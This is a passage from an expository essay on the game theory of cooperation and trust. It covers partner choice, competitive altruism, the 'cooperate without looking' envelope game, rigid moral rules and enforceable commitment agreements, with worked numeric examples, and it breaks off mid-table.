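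Suppose that half of all partners provide 1 per round and the other half provide 3, and that switching to a new one means losing 2. Someone with a poor partner and five rounds left will get 5 if she stays and an average of 8 if she leaves. In the last round, she would get 1 by staying and an average of 0 by leaving. If all partners provided 2, she would never have a reason to leave. High standards are therefore worthwhile only if partners differ and enough rounds remain to benefit from a better one.

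Mutation solves the first problem because it keeps producing individuals who are more or less cooperative than average. In McNamara's model, the final level of cooperation depends heavily on the amount of this variation. When there is enough, choosy individuals do well. Uncooperative individuals then keep losing their partners and have to search again, so cooperative ones do well too. Cooperation can develop this way even in a population that starts out uncooperative. Lifespan also matters, and Sattary mentions it as a reason why long-lived cooperative animals, including humans, often change partners.

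In Frank's model, honest people stop inspecting strangers when nearly everyone is honest. Individuals in McNamara's model also have less reason to be choosy when nearly all partners are good, but a steady supply of poor partners keeps choosiness useful. This makes McNamara's mechanism more durable than Frank's, but it also means that cooperation persists partly because some individuals continue to cooperate less.

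### Competing to be the most generous

If people can compare several candidates, a candidate has to be better than the others as well as good enough to keep. Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, discusses how this competition can lead to ever greater generosity when individuals differ in how generous they are and can choose their partners.

In the trust game, a trustee who can bind himself to return any part of the 6 euros could return 3.10 and keep 2.90 if he has no rivals. If a second trustee can bind himself too, an offer of 3.10 loses to one of 3.20, and the bidding continues until both offer almost 6. A limit is therefore most valuable to its owner when rivals lack it, because once everyone has it, most of the gain goes to the person choosing a partner.

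When people compete for partners, the scarcer side gains. A proposer with 4 euros to divide could keep 3 if two responders were willing to accept, but would have to offer 3 if two proposers were competing for one responder. This is a difficulty for Baumard, André and Sperber, who argue that partner choice explains why people care about fairness. Debove, André and Baumard acknowledge it in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015), where they note that people in experiments become over-generous or over-selfish when they compete for partners. An equal division makes more sense when both parties have equally good alternatives, because neither will accept much less than half. Partner choice therefore explains fairness between people in similar positions more easily than fairness between a large employer and someone who badly needs a job.

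### Choosing a helper or repaying one

Indirect reciprocity is another way generous people can benefit from their reputation, and researchers often confuse it with partner choice. In indirect reciprocity, someone who helps a stranger later receives help from a third person who knows about it. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from reputation-based partner choice, in which people who have seen or heard about the help want the helper as a partner.

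Suppose Ann gives up 1 unit so that Bob gains 3, and Carol sees this. Under indirect reciprocity, Carol then gives up 1 so that Ann gains 3. Ann gains 2 overall, but Carol has lost 1 and needs a reason to be generous. Under partner choice, Carol instead chooses to work with Ann for five rounds, each earning 2 per round. Ann gains 9 after subtracting the 1 she gave up to help Bob, and Carol gains 10. Carol does not have to sacrifice anything to reward Ann, a point that *Why humans might help strangers* also makes.

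The distinction matters because rewarding and punishing by indirect reciprocity is difficult. If people help only those with a good record, someone who refuses to help a cheat damages her own record. She may help everyone to protect it, which lets cheats prosper. People can avoid this by distinguishing justified refusals from unjustified ones, but that requires more information. Roberts and colleagues report mixed experimental evidence on whether people do it. Someone who avoids a cheat as a partner doesn't have this problem because she can work with someone else.

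| | Indirect reciprocity | Reputation-based partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the helper gains | Help from someone who pays for it | A partnership that benefits both |
| What others respond to | What the helper did in the past | How valuable the helper seems as a future partner |
| Must the original help benefit anyone? | Yes | No, if it still shows ability or good intentions |
| Does generosity escalate? | No | Yes |

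The third row of the table gives a reason to doubt that competition for partners will do good. Roberts and colleagues mention experiments in which people contributed to a group project even when their contribution could not affect whether it succeeded. If people give in order to look like good partners, a wasteful gift may work as well as a useful one.

The two mechanisms can also support each other. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports simulations of indirect reciprocity in which some individuals preferred to help those with a good record and others accepted whoever they met. Choosy strategies settled at about half of the population, which was enough to keep average cooperation at about 88 per cent despite occasional invasions by defectors.

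### Experiments with people

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested whether people become more generous to attract partners. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two adults could each donate between 0 and 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the donations. One of the two then played another game with a third person. In two conditions, this player was picked at random, and the conditions differed in what the third person knew about the donations. In another condition, the third person chose which of the two to play with.

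Barclay and Willer found that people gave more when a future partner could see their donations, and more still when that partner could choose between two donors. The more generous donor was also chosen more often. The second increase matters most because it separates the effect of competition from a general wish to look good. People also became more sceptical of generosity when there was more to gain from faking it, so competition may make generosity more common but less informative.

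*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* failed to reproduce the extra effect. Participants could help or punish others, but they did not invest significantly more when observers could choose between them than when observers merely watched. The study suggests this may be because the chosen person became the trustee in a trust game and might receive nothing, whereas in the earlier experiment the chosen person's new partner had fresh money to share. People may compete only if being chosen is clearly worth something, as the theory would predict, but these experiments do not show that competition appears wherever people choose their partners.

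Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, studied larger groups and let people make and break connections with each other. The experiment involved 785 participants in 40 networks, which averaged 20 people each. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, later analysed the same data and describe the procedure in detail. Each group began with a fifth of all possible connections. In every round, a participant could spend 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100, or spend nothing, and had to treat all neighbours alike. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

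The conditions differed in how easily people could change neighbours. In one, the network never changed, and in another, the experimenters reshuffled it at random after every round. In the other two, the computer selected 10 or 30 per cent of all pairs after each round. One member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done and could then make or break the connection between them.

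Cooperation declined over time in the fixed and reshuffled networks and when the computer selected only 10 per cent of pairs, but it stayed high when the computer selected 30 per cent. Participants tended to break connections with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

The payoffs help to explain why speed mattered. Someone whose neighbours all cooperate earns 50 points from each if she cooperates and 100 if she defects. She therefore earns more by defecting unless she loses more than half of her cooperating neighbours as a result. At the slower rate, a cooperator had only a 5 per cent chance after each round to drop a particular defector, since the computer let just one member of each selected pair decide. Over five rounds, that chance was about 23 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent at the faster rate. Defectors therefore faced the loss of more than half of their cooperating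 neighbours only at the faster rate.

Jordan and colleagues concluded that defectors in the faster networks were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps because they hoped to attract new neighbours. The pattern was not perfectly clear, because over the whole game defectors in every condition switched to cooperating more often when more of their neighbours cooperated. But if the explanation is right, people were cooperating with potential partners in mind as well as current ones, which distinguishes competition for partners from ordinary reciprocity.

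Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, studied 1,529 people in 90 networks and found the most cooperation when people could change their connections at an intermediate rate. When people could rarely change their connections, they kept many of them, including some to defectors. The theoretical examples suggest that very frequent change could also reduce cooperation, because a cheat who can always find new partners does not need to keep any.

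*The strength of dynamic ties* (Harrell, Melamed and Simpson, 2018) reports that people who could change some of their connections cooperated more, even in the connections they could not change. Partner choice may therefore have some effect on relationships that nobody can leave, such as those between relatives or colleagues, as long as people also have others that they can leave.

### Help that nobody sees

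In all these experiments, people chose partners based on what they could see. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, argues that partner choice reduces help that nobody sees. Someone in a good relationship has a stake in her partner's welfare, because she would lose the benefits of the relationship if the partner died, went bankrupt or moved away. This gives her a reason to help even if the partner never finds out. But her stake is smaller if she can easily replace the partner.

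In Barclay's model, each partner pays c per round to give the other b, and the relationship continues after each round with probability w. It is therefore worth (b − c)/(1 − w) on average. Suppose that an agent can pay a to raise her partner's chance of remaining available by Δw. If the partner is lost, she finds an equally good replacement with probability f. Secret help makes a difference only if it saves a partner whom she could not have replaced, so it pays when

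(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, a relationship is worth 10. If helping in secret raises an agent's chance of keeping her partner by 0.1, she should give up at most 1 to help when she could never replace him, and at most 0.2 when she could replace him 80 per cent of the time.

Helping when others can see has an additional benefit, because if she refuses, with probability d both her partner and the potential replacement stop cooperating with her. The table shows the most she should give up to help in each case.

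| | No replacement available | Replacement available 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees whether she helps | 1 | 0.2 |
| Others see, and always hold a refusal against her (d = 1) | 9 | 9.8 |
| Others see, but hold it against her one time in five (d = 0.2) | 2.6 | 2.1 |

When observers always hold a refusal against her, partner choice makes visible help slightly more worthwhile, because a good reputation also secures her a replacement partner. When they rarely do, the weaker stake outweighs this benefit, and partner choice reduces even visible help. The effect reverses at d = Δw/(1 − w), which is 0.5 in this example. Being seen always makes help more worthwhile in Barclay's model, so the reduction comes from the possibility of replacing a partner, not from observation.

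Competition for partners rewards people for seeming cooperative and may leave them with less reason to be cooperative in private. This is a serious objection to the idea that competition can take the place of commitment, because a limit on cheating is valuable because it holds even when cheating would go unnoticed. Barclay warns that competition could produce a superficial form of cooperation, in which people help for show and replace a partner who really needs them.

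Barclay's evidence for this is indirect. In earlier experiments by Pleasant and Barclay, participants were less willing to save an existing partner when a good alternative was available. They would pay anonymously to keep a cooperative partner in the game but were not particularly inclined to pay to increase that partner's earnings, which suggests that they cared about what the partner could do for them. As tentative support, Barclay also cites a survey in the United States and Japan, in which people who could more easily change relationships trusted others more in general but were not more intimate with their friends.

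The model leaves out guilt and affection, which may lead people to help in secret even when they could replace a partner. But adding these feelings means relying on conscience, which the competition account was supposed to do without. Barclay himself suggests that people should look for partners who would find it hard to leave, for example because of a long courtship, a legal contract, shared secrets or a shared home. If that is right, people benefit most from the freedom to choose a partner when they can then limit their freedom to leave.

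### People whom nobody chooses

Partner choice works partly by making cheats worse off. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that selfish players in an experiment by Rand and colleagues often became isolated. After exclusion, players who had originally refused to contribute were twice as eager to cooperate. Exclusion can therefore reform people if someone gives them another chance. In Barclay's main model, however, agents who hold another's refusal against her never cooperate with her again. He finds similar results if she can restore her reputation by cooperating first and letting a partner exploit her for a round.

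But some people without a partner have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example with lasting partnerships, three quarters of the people in the pool were defectors, so a cooperator who entered it lost 0.25 per round on average, while one with a lasting partner earned 2. Most of the harm from letting people leave cheats falls on newcomers and people who have lost a partner by accident. They would do even worse if others assumed that anyone without a partner was a cheat.

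Others may be willing to cooperate but have little to offer. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* notes that the best partners are both willing and able to help. An honest person who is poor or ill may therefore lose out to a less honest one with more to give. Barclay connects this with what the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called the Banker's Paradox. Banks prefer to lend to people who hardly need the money. Similarly, the people who most need help are the least attractive partners, and partner choice makes their position worse.

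Partner choice can also increase inequality among people who all cooperate. Suppose two people can each give a partner 4 per round and two others can each give 2, and giving always takes 1 from the giver. If paired at random, the more productive two would earn 1.67 each on average and the less productive two 2.33, because the less productive would often receive more than they gave. If they can choose, the productive two will pair up and earn 3 each, which leaves the others with 1 each. The total is 8 either way. Barclay cites experiments by Stallen and colleagues that found such a pattern, in which more productive people paired up and the less productive were left with each other.

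## The view that trust goes to those who refuse to weigh temptations

Partner choice rewards people for conduct that others see, but someone who behaved well when little was at stake might still give in to a large temptation. Some theorists therefore think that people also pay attention to how others decide, and trust those who cooperate without first asking what they could gain by cheating.

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking two colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, while the other first asks how many pages it has. The second may agree too, but her question suggests that she would refuse if the paper were long. The idea goes back to the biologist Robert Trivers, who wrote in 1971 that people should distrust someone who makes up for a misdeed out of calculation, because the same calculation may lead that person to cheat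 later.

### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues express the idea in a game that an agent and her partner may play for many rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Chance sets the agent's temptation to defect, which is either low or high. A sealed envelope contains the amount.
2. The agent decides whether to open the envelope.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. Her partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

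When the agent cooperates, she receives a and her partner receives b. When she defects, her partner receives d, which is negative, and she receives c_l if the temptation is low or c_h if it is high. Both c_l and c_h are greater than a. The temptation is low with probability p, which is greater than one half.

Suppose cooperation gives each of them 1 and the chance of another round is 0.8. A relationship then lasts five rounds on average, so it is worth 5 to each of them if she always cooperates. The temptation to defect is worth 2 in 80 per cent of rounds and 10 in the rest, and the partner loses 10 from a defection.

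If the agent looks and finds a temptation of 10, she does better to take it and lose a relationship worth 5. If she does not look, she compares the relationship with the average temptation, which is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. This is less than 5, so she cooperates. Her partner knows that an agent who looks will cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds and defect in the rest, which gives him 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per round. He is better off alone, so he leaves any agent who looks, and she keeps the envelope closed.

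In general, cooperation without looking requires two conditions:

- The relationship is worth at least as much to the agent as the average temptation: a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h
- A partner who stays with an agent who looks loses on average: pb + (1 − p)d < 0

If the relationship is worth at least as much as the high temptation, the agent will cooperate even after looking, so her partner has no reason to mind her looking. In the example, this is true when the chance of another round is 0.9 or more. Between about 0.72 and 0.9, she can be a reliable partner only by not looking.

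The table shows what the agent and her partner earn in total, depending on what he reacts to.

| What the agent does | Partner leaves if she looks or defects | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Looks and cooperates only when the temptation is low | 2.8 and −1.2 | 7.8 and −3.3 |
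| Always defects | 3.6 and −10 | 3.6 and −10 |

If the partner judged the agent only by what she did, she would look, earning 7.8 while he lost 3.3. Many rounds might pass before she did anything he could object to. By reacting to her looking, he avoids most of that loss and gives her a reason not to look.

High temptations must be neither too rare nor too common. If they came up in fewer than one round in eleven, the partner would gain on average from an agent who looked, and he would tolerate the occasional defection. If they came up in more than three rounds in eight, the average temptation would exceed 5, and the agent would defect without opening the envelope. The partner would also stay with an agent who looked if he lost 3 instead of 10 from a defection, because he would then gain 0.2 per round on average.

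Hoffman and colleagues argue that even a small chance that the agent will look makes it worthwhile for her partner to react to looking. If she never looks, he earns 5 whether he cares about looking or not. They also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, and found that cooperation without looking was stable only if enough partners left agents who looked. In the example, more than about 56 per cent of partners must do so.

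The simulations matter because few people consciously work out that they should avoid looking. They just feel that looking would be wrong, and this feeling can spread if it benefits those who have it. But the simulated populations did not always become cooperative. If partners always leave after one round, agents do best to defect, and if agents always defect, partners do best to leave. A population can get stuck in this state however valuable the relationships could have been.

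### A version with a single meeting

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, point out a weakness in the repeated version, which assumes that an agent who has looked will defect whatever she finds. This makes sense within the game, because her partner is about to leave and even a temptation of 2 is better than 1. In reality, someone who looked and found little to gain would probably cooperate.

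In their own version, the partner sees whether the agent has looked, then decides whether to stay before she acts. If he leaves, both get 0. If he stays, she cooperates or defects and the game ends. A low temptation is now worth less to her than cooperating, so an agent who looks will defect only when the temptation is high.

In one of their examples, cooperation gives each player 4. Defection gives the agent 1 when the temptation is low and 5 when it is high, and it costs the partner 2 or 10 respectively. The outcome depends on how often the temptation is low:

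| Chance that the temptation is low | What happens | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The partner leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | The agent cooperates without looking | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | The agent looks and cooperates only when the temptation is low | 4.2 | 1.2 |

In the first case, the agent would gain 4.6 on average by defecting without looking, so her partner cannot trust her whatever she does. In the second, defecting without looking would gain her only 3.4, so she cooperates. Looking would earn her 4.6 if her partner stayed, but he would lose 4.4 on average, so he would leave. In the third, the high temptation is rare enough that he accepts the risk and stays even if she looks, so she looks.

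If d_h is the partner's payoff from a defection at the high temptation, the agent cooperates without looking when

(c_h − a)/(c_h − c_l) ≤ p < −d_h/(b − d_h)

In the example, p has to be between 0.25 and about 0.71. Cooperation is therefore most reliable when the agent faces strong temptations moderately often. Making them rarer can leave her partner worse off, because he no longer has a reason to insist that she stay ignorant.

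The range also depends on whether the defections that benefit the agent most also harm the partner most. If a defection reduced the partner's payoff by 10 when the agent had little to gain and by only 2 when the agent had a lot to gain, the range would shrink to between 0.25 and 0.33. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents and 100 partners who imitated their more successful peers, starting with agents who always defected and partners who always left. The populations reached the outcomes in the table without anyone reasoning about the game.

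### A weaker kind of commitment

Critics of Frank and Gauthier ask why a rational agent would keep a limit once it went against her interests. In the envelope game, she doesn't know when this has happened. She cooperates because, given what she knows, cooperating is the better choice.

Hilbe and colleagues describe this as a different kind of commitment from Frank's. Frank's honest person may be bound to an act that never benefits him when the time comes, whereas the agent in the envelope game only refuses to let her decision depend on the exact size of the gain. Her refusal can't support cooperation if cheating would be better for her on average, as it would be for the trustee who can keep all 6 euros every time.

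The two accounts also differ in what a mimic would have to fake. Frank has to assume that people cannot evolve to show the signs of a conscience and then cheat, whereas the envelope game requires that they cannot look while seeming not to. Hoffman and colleagues consider the second assumption more realistic, because gathering information often takes time or requires asking questions, which others can notice.

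The agent would like to look in secret, which in the repeated example would raise her total from 5 to 7.8 if nobody ever noticed. But her partner does not need to be very observant to remove this gain. If he notices about 31 per cent of her looks, and leaves when he does, she does no better than if she had kept the envelope closed. In the single meeting with a 40 per cent chance of a low temptation, 13 per cent is enough, because she loses everything if he notices before she acts. But he has to notice sometimes, and someone who goes through the accounts alone at night may run no risk of being noticed.

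A greater difficulty is that people learn of some temptations without looking for them. A cashier alone with an open till can see the money, and a bribe usually comes with a stated amount. Once the agent in the example knows that she could gain 10, nothing in the model stops her from taking it. Only something like the guilt that Frank describes would stop her. Refusing to look can therefore protect a partner against temptations that the agent would have to discover or calculate, but not against those she learns of without looking.

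### What a trustworthy person refuses to consider

The argument applies only to weighing one's own gains and losses. Hoffman and colleagues note that voters want politicians to consider how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect their own chances of re-election. A politician who supports gay marriage only after it becomes popular gives its supporters reason to worry about what he will do if opinion changes again. Supporters of women's rights may also distrust him, even if he has always voted with them, because his reasons for doing so could disappear.

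Hoffman and colleagues explain several features of close relationships in the same way. Suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship because it shows that one partner has thought about the downsides of staying. Friends may take offence when someone repays a favour immediately, since this suggests that at least one of them is keeping count. Love may lead people to ignore more attractive partners, so they lose opportunities but become worth investing in. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on love fits Frank's theory as well as theirs. However, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports more direct experimental support for the idea that people avoid calculating to seem trustworthy.

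The model may also explain some of the help people give when nobody sees, even though competition for partners tends to discourage such help. In a variant of the envelope game, the chance of another round varies, and the agent learns it when she looks. She may then gain trust by not checking whether she will meet her partner again, so she will sometimes cooperate with one she never meets again. Similarly, people who habitually do not check whether anyone is watching will behave well in private too. But not checking earns trust only if others can tell.

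### Rules that leave no room for excuses

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026), which Fitouchi lists as in press at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, offers a rival explanation of rigid rules. In this explanation, observers struggle to tell a good excuse from a false one, a problem that arises only after someone has failed to cooperate. Gross's commentary on the paper, the University of Zurich's *The free-rider detection problem* (2026), contrasts a police officer, who may fine a speeding driver whatever the driver's reason, with a teacher, who may extend a deadline for a student with a good reason.

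Lie-Panis and colleagues give the example of two roommates. If each cleans the flat when they think it is their turn, nobody has to scrub the bathroom while ill or overworked. But a lazy roommate can claim to be overworked, and the other cannot easily check. If they clean on fixed days instead, anyone who misses a day has plainly broken the rule. The rule prevents false excuses, but it also makes people clean when they have a good reason not to.

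The model begins with a common project. A contributor gives the others a benefit worth 0.75 and normally loses 0.5. One person in five faces hardship, which raises the loss to 2, so the group is better off if that person does not contribute. Others can see who contributes but are not always sure why someone did not. A person who could easily have contributed but did not passes for a hardship case with probability 0.3, which Lie-Panis and colleagues call plausible deniability.

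Each person then meets a series of strangers. A stranger can pay 1 to give her 2, and she can either pay 1 to give 2 back or keep everything. The first stranger knows only how she behaved in the project. Once someone has trusted her, later strangers know whether she returned the most recent favour.

People contribute under two stable arrangements, a flexible norm and a rigid norm. Under both, strangers trust contributors and distrust those who did not contribute and have no apparent excuse. Under the flexible norm, but not the rigid one, strangers also trust non-contributors who seem to have faced hardship.

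People differ in patience, δ, which is how much they value now receiving 1 in the next round. Someone with a patience of 0.5 values 1 in the next round as much as 0.5 now. The table shows the minimum patience at which each act is worthwhile. In the formulas, c is the cost of trusting someone or returning their trust, b is the benefit to the other person, γ is the ordinary cost of contributing, γ_H is its cost under hardship, and ε is plausible deniability.

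| Act | Flexible norm | Rigid norm |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing under normal conditions | γ/((1 − ε)b) = 0.36 | γ/b = 0.25 |
| Contributing under hardship | Never worthwhile | γ_H/(γ_H + b − c) = 0.67 |
| Returning a stranger's trust | c/b = 0.5 | c/b = 0.5 |

The first row concerns people who plan to cheat the first stranger who trusts them and keep the 2. Under the flexible norm, contributing raises the chance that this stranger trusts them from 0.3 to 1. They give up 0.5 now to gain 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average in the next round, which is worthwhile if their patience is at least 0.5/1.4. Under the rigid norm, excuses don't help, so contributing raises the chance from 0 to 1 and gains them 2. In the second row, someone who pays 2 under hardship can earn 1 in every later round by returning each stranger's trust, which is worthwhile only for quite patient people.

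People with a patience between 0.25 and 0.36 are opportunists, who contribute under the rigid norm but make excuses under the flexible one. They cheat strangers under both norms, because returning trust requires a patience of 0.5.

Suppose there are 1,000 people whose patience is evenly spread between 0 and 1. Under the flexible norm, 200 people face real hardship and about 86 others pass for hardship cases. Only 100 of these 286 people, or 35 per cent, would return a stranger's trust. A stranger who pays 1 for a chance of getting 2 back needs that chance to be at least 50 per cent, so strangers will stop accepting excuses and the flexible norm will collapse. Under the rigid norm, 667 people contribute, including 67 who face hardship. About 70 per cent of contributors would return a stranger's trust, so they are worth trusting.

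In a more patient population, the flexible norm can survive. If 80 per cent of people would return trust and only 10 per cent were impatient enough to make false excuses, about 71 per cent of those with an apparent excuse would be trustworthy. Lie-Panis and colleagues find the same pattern over a wide range of conditions. As people become less patient and excuses become easier to fake, the flexible norm fails first. The rigid norm lasts longer, but it also fails if people are so impatient that even contributors are not worth trusting.

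### When exceptions should be allowed

Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that people will allow exceptions when hardship is hard to fake. For example, women in late pregnancy often get a seat on public transport, while women in early pregnancy rarely do, even though their needs may be similar. They also expect rules to be more flexible among friends and relatives than among strangers, and stricter for people who seem impulsive, such as young children. The envelope game instead predicts that people will tolerate calculation when defecting brings little gain or does little harm.

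| | Refusing to look | Closing off excuses |
|---|---|---|
| What observers want to know | Will she hold out against a rare, large temptation? | Did she have a good reason not to cooperate? |
| She weighs the cost and then cooperates | She loses trust | She keeps trust |
| Observers can verify her reason | This does not help if the reason is her own gain | They can allow an exception |
| Calculation or exceptions do no damage when | Temptations are small or defections do little harm | People are patient and excuses are hard to fake |

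The accounts disagree most clearly about someone who hesitates and then does the right thing. For Lie-Panis and colleagues, only her contribution matters, whereas in the envelope game her partner should leave. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which observers judged people more harshly for taking longer to consider a taboo trade-off, such as one involving love or life, even if those people made the right choice. This supports the envelope game for taboos, but most everyday rules do not work that way. Few people would blame a driver for wondering whether to run a red light if she then stopped.

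A flexible norm also requires people to weigh the burden of following it, which the envelope game forbids. A roommate cannot decide whether she is too ill to clean without thinking about how hard cleaning would be for her. If people trust only those who never consider such burdens, nobody can use an exception for hardship without losing trust.

The conflict seems sharpest among friends, where one account predicts flexibility and the other predicts that people will avoid calculating. Both may be right, because people may accept hardship as an excuse but object to a friend who considers her own advantage. They readily forgive a friend who cancels dinner because she is ill, but would resent it if she asked what she gained from the friendship. However, the envelope game does not straightforwardly predict that close friends will object to calculation. The more valuable a relationship is, the larger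 the temptation it can withstand, so looking at the temptation should matter less in the closest friendships unless the temptations are larger there too.

Different explanations could also hold for different rules. Lie-Panis and colleagues accept that refusing to weigh temptations can signal commitment, and they regard their own account as complementary. They also mention that rules can save effort. *Resource-rational contractualism* develops this idea by treating rules as shortcuts to agreements that people lack the time or information to negotiate. If saving effort were the main purpose of rigid rules, people should be willing to set them aside whenever they had time to talk.

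### What rigidity costs

Ignoring temptations can be wasteful even for the two people involved. Suppose the high temptation in the repeated example were 15 instead of 10. The average temptation would be 4.6, so the agent would still cooperate without looking. But if she defected at the high temptation and gave her partner 12 of the 15, she would keep 3 and he would end with 2, whereas cooperation gives them 1 each. Both would gain, but she would have to look to know when to defect, and he would have to trust her to share the money.

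Hoffman and colleagues also argue that policies based on taboos, such as bans on euthanasia, are bad for society because people who support a ban seem more trustworthy while others are harmed by it. The game does not show this, because it has no outsiders, and a ban may have benefits unrelated to its supporters' reputations. But the game does suggest a reason to be suspicious when people gain trust by refusing to discuss harm to someone else.

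The loss from the rigid norm is easier to measure. Among the 1,000 people with evenly spread patience, 600 contribute under normal conditions, and each contribution produces a net gain of 0.25, for a total of 150. The 67 who contribute under hardship each waste 1.25, which reduces the total to about 67. The flexible norm would produce about 129 if it could last, but in this population it cannot. The rigid norm therefore produces about half as much as the flexible norm would, but more than if nobody contributed.

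Where both norms can last, Lie-Panis and colleagues estimate that the rigid one reduces what the common project produces by between 33 and 71 per cent of its maximum output. This estimate excludes later dealings with strangers. In the example, hardship prevents 33 people who would have returned a stranger's trust from contributing. Strangers then refuse to trust them, so they never get a chance to prove themselves trustworthy.

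A rigid rule does not have to demand anything useful, either. Lie-Panis and colleagues show that both norms are stable under exactly the same conditions even if contributions benefit nobody, as with some initiation rites and tests of loyalty. People contribute only to gain the trust of strangers, so the project's value does not affect their decision.

A rigid norm can also outlast the distrust that justified it. In a variant of the model that Lie-Panis and colleagues describe, strangers never trust anyone who has failed to contribute. Such a person would cheat a stranger who did trust her, because later strangers would refuse her however she behaved, and this gives strangers good reason not to trust her. A population patient enough for the flexible norm could therefore remain under the rigid one and continue to shut out people who failed to contribute only because they were having a hard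 time.

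## The view that limits must be enforced by agreements or readable code

Conscience, reputation and a refusal to weigh temptations win trust only if observers can tell them from imitations. Supporters of enforcement would rather not rely on observers being able to do so. They want to make limits binding, through an agreement that penalises breaches, or open to inspection, so that partners can read how an agent will act before dealing with it. They usually test these ideas on the prisoner's dilemma, where limiting only one player achieves nothing.

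### Agreements with compensation

The computer scientist The Anh Han has modelled such agreements with Pereira, Lenaerts and others. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises these models. Before the game, a player can propose that both sides cooperate. The proposer pays to arrange the deal, and a partner who accepts it and then defects owes compensation.

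Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, that arranging a deal costs 0.2, and that the compensation is 1.5. If the partner refuses the deal, both players defect and neither pays anything.

| The proposer's partner | Partner earns | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and cooperates | 1 | 0.8 |
| Accepts and defects | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |
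| Is a proposer too | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row follows a rule from *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020). When two proposers meet, only one has to arrange the deal, so each bears half the cost on average.

A faker, who accepts the deal and then defects, receives 2 and pays 1.5 in compensation, leaving 0.5, while an honest acceptor gets 1. Faking earns less than accepting honestly once the compensation exceeds 1, the amount a faker saves by not cooperating. Above 1.2, the proposer gains from meeting a faker. With compensation of only 0.5, a faker would earn 1.5 and the proposer would lose 0.7.

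The proposer must prove a breach and collect the money, though she doesn't need to judge her partner's character. With compensation of 1.5, she must succeed more than two thirds of the time to make cheating unprofitable. If she succeeds only half the time, a faker expects to pay 0.75 and cheating is worthwhile again. The models assume that something like a court establishes the breach and enforces payment.

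Han reports that these agreements produce more cooperation than punishing defectors without a prior deal. One likely reason is that a punisher lowers her own payoff each time she punishes a defector, whereas a proposer recovers her losses from fakers and avoids cooperating with people who refuse. Experiments with people provide some support. Ogbo and colleagues describe one by Chen and Komorita in which members of a group could pledge contributions to a shared project before deciding what to give. Pledging increased cooperation, but the effect depended on how binding the pledge was.

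Some deals also require one party to pay the other for keeping them. Ogbo and colleagues consider two firms that would do best by investing in different technologies, although one technology is more profitable. Suppose the firm with the more profitable technology would earn 5 and the other 3, and the first firm pays 0.4 to arrange the deal. If it also gives the second firm 0.8, both end with 3.8. Without this payment, neither firm would want to commit to the less profitable technology.

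### Accepting deals without proposing them

Compensation deters fakers, but not people who honour every deal and leave others to propose them. When such an acceptor meets a proposer, the acceptor earns 1 and the proposer only 0.8. If everyone became an acceptor, nobody would propose deals.

Han answers that these acceptors defect when they meet each other, because neither has proposed a deal. Let x be the share of proposers in a population of proposers and acceptors. A proposer earns 0.9x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 + 0.1x on average, and an acceptor earns x. When half the population are proposers, proposers earn 0.85 and acceptors 0.5. The two do equally well when proposers make up eight ninths of the population. Acceptors therefore survive as a small minority, and two of them meet in only one of every 81 encounters.

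The result depends on the cost of arranging a deal. If the cost were 0.8, proposers would make up only a third of the population, and four in nine encounters would end in mutual defection. If it were more than 1, nobody would propose. Han finds that proposers do especially well if they insist on sharing the cost. In the original example, a proposer and an acceptor who split the cost would each earn 0.9, so the acceptor would gain nothing by waiting for others to propose.

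This answer does not cover people who cooperate even without a deal. In a population of proposers and such cooperators, the cooperators would earn 1 from everyone and lose nothing to arranging deals. They could replace the proposers, and defectors could then exploit them because nobody would ask for compensation. Proposers could return once defectors were common, since proposers earn 0.9 from each other while defectors earn nothing. Agreements may therefore become less common when they seem least necessary, much as inspection does in Frank's model.

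### What to do about people who refuse

When two people negotiate, a proposer can decline to cooperate with someone who won't commit. In a group, declining also punishes everyone who was willing. Suppose five people can each contribute 1 to a project that triples the contributions and divides the result equally among all five. If one of them refuses to commit, the other four could go ahead anyway, call the project off, or spend 0.2 each to restrict the refuser to a quarter of a normal share.

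| Response to one refusal | Each willing member earns | The refuser earns |
|---|---|---|
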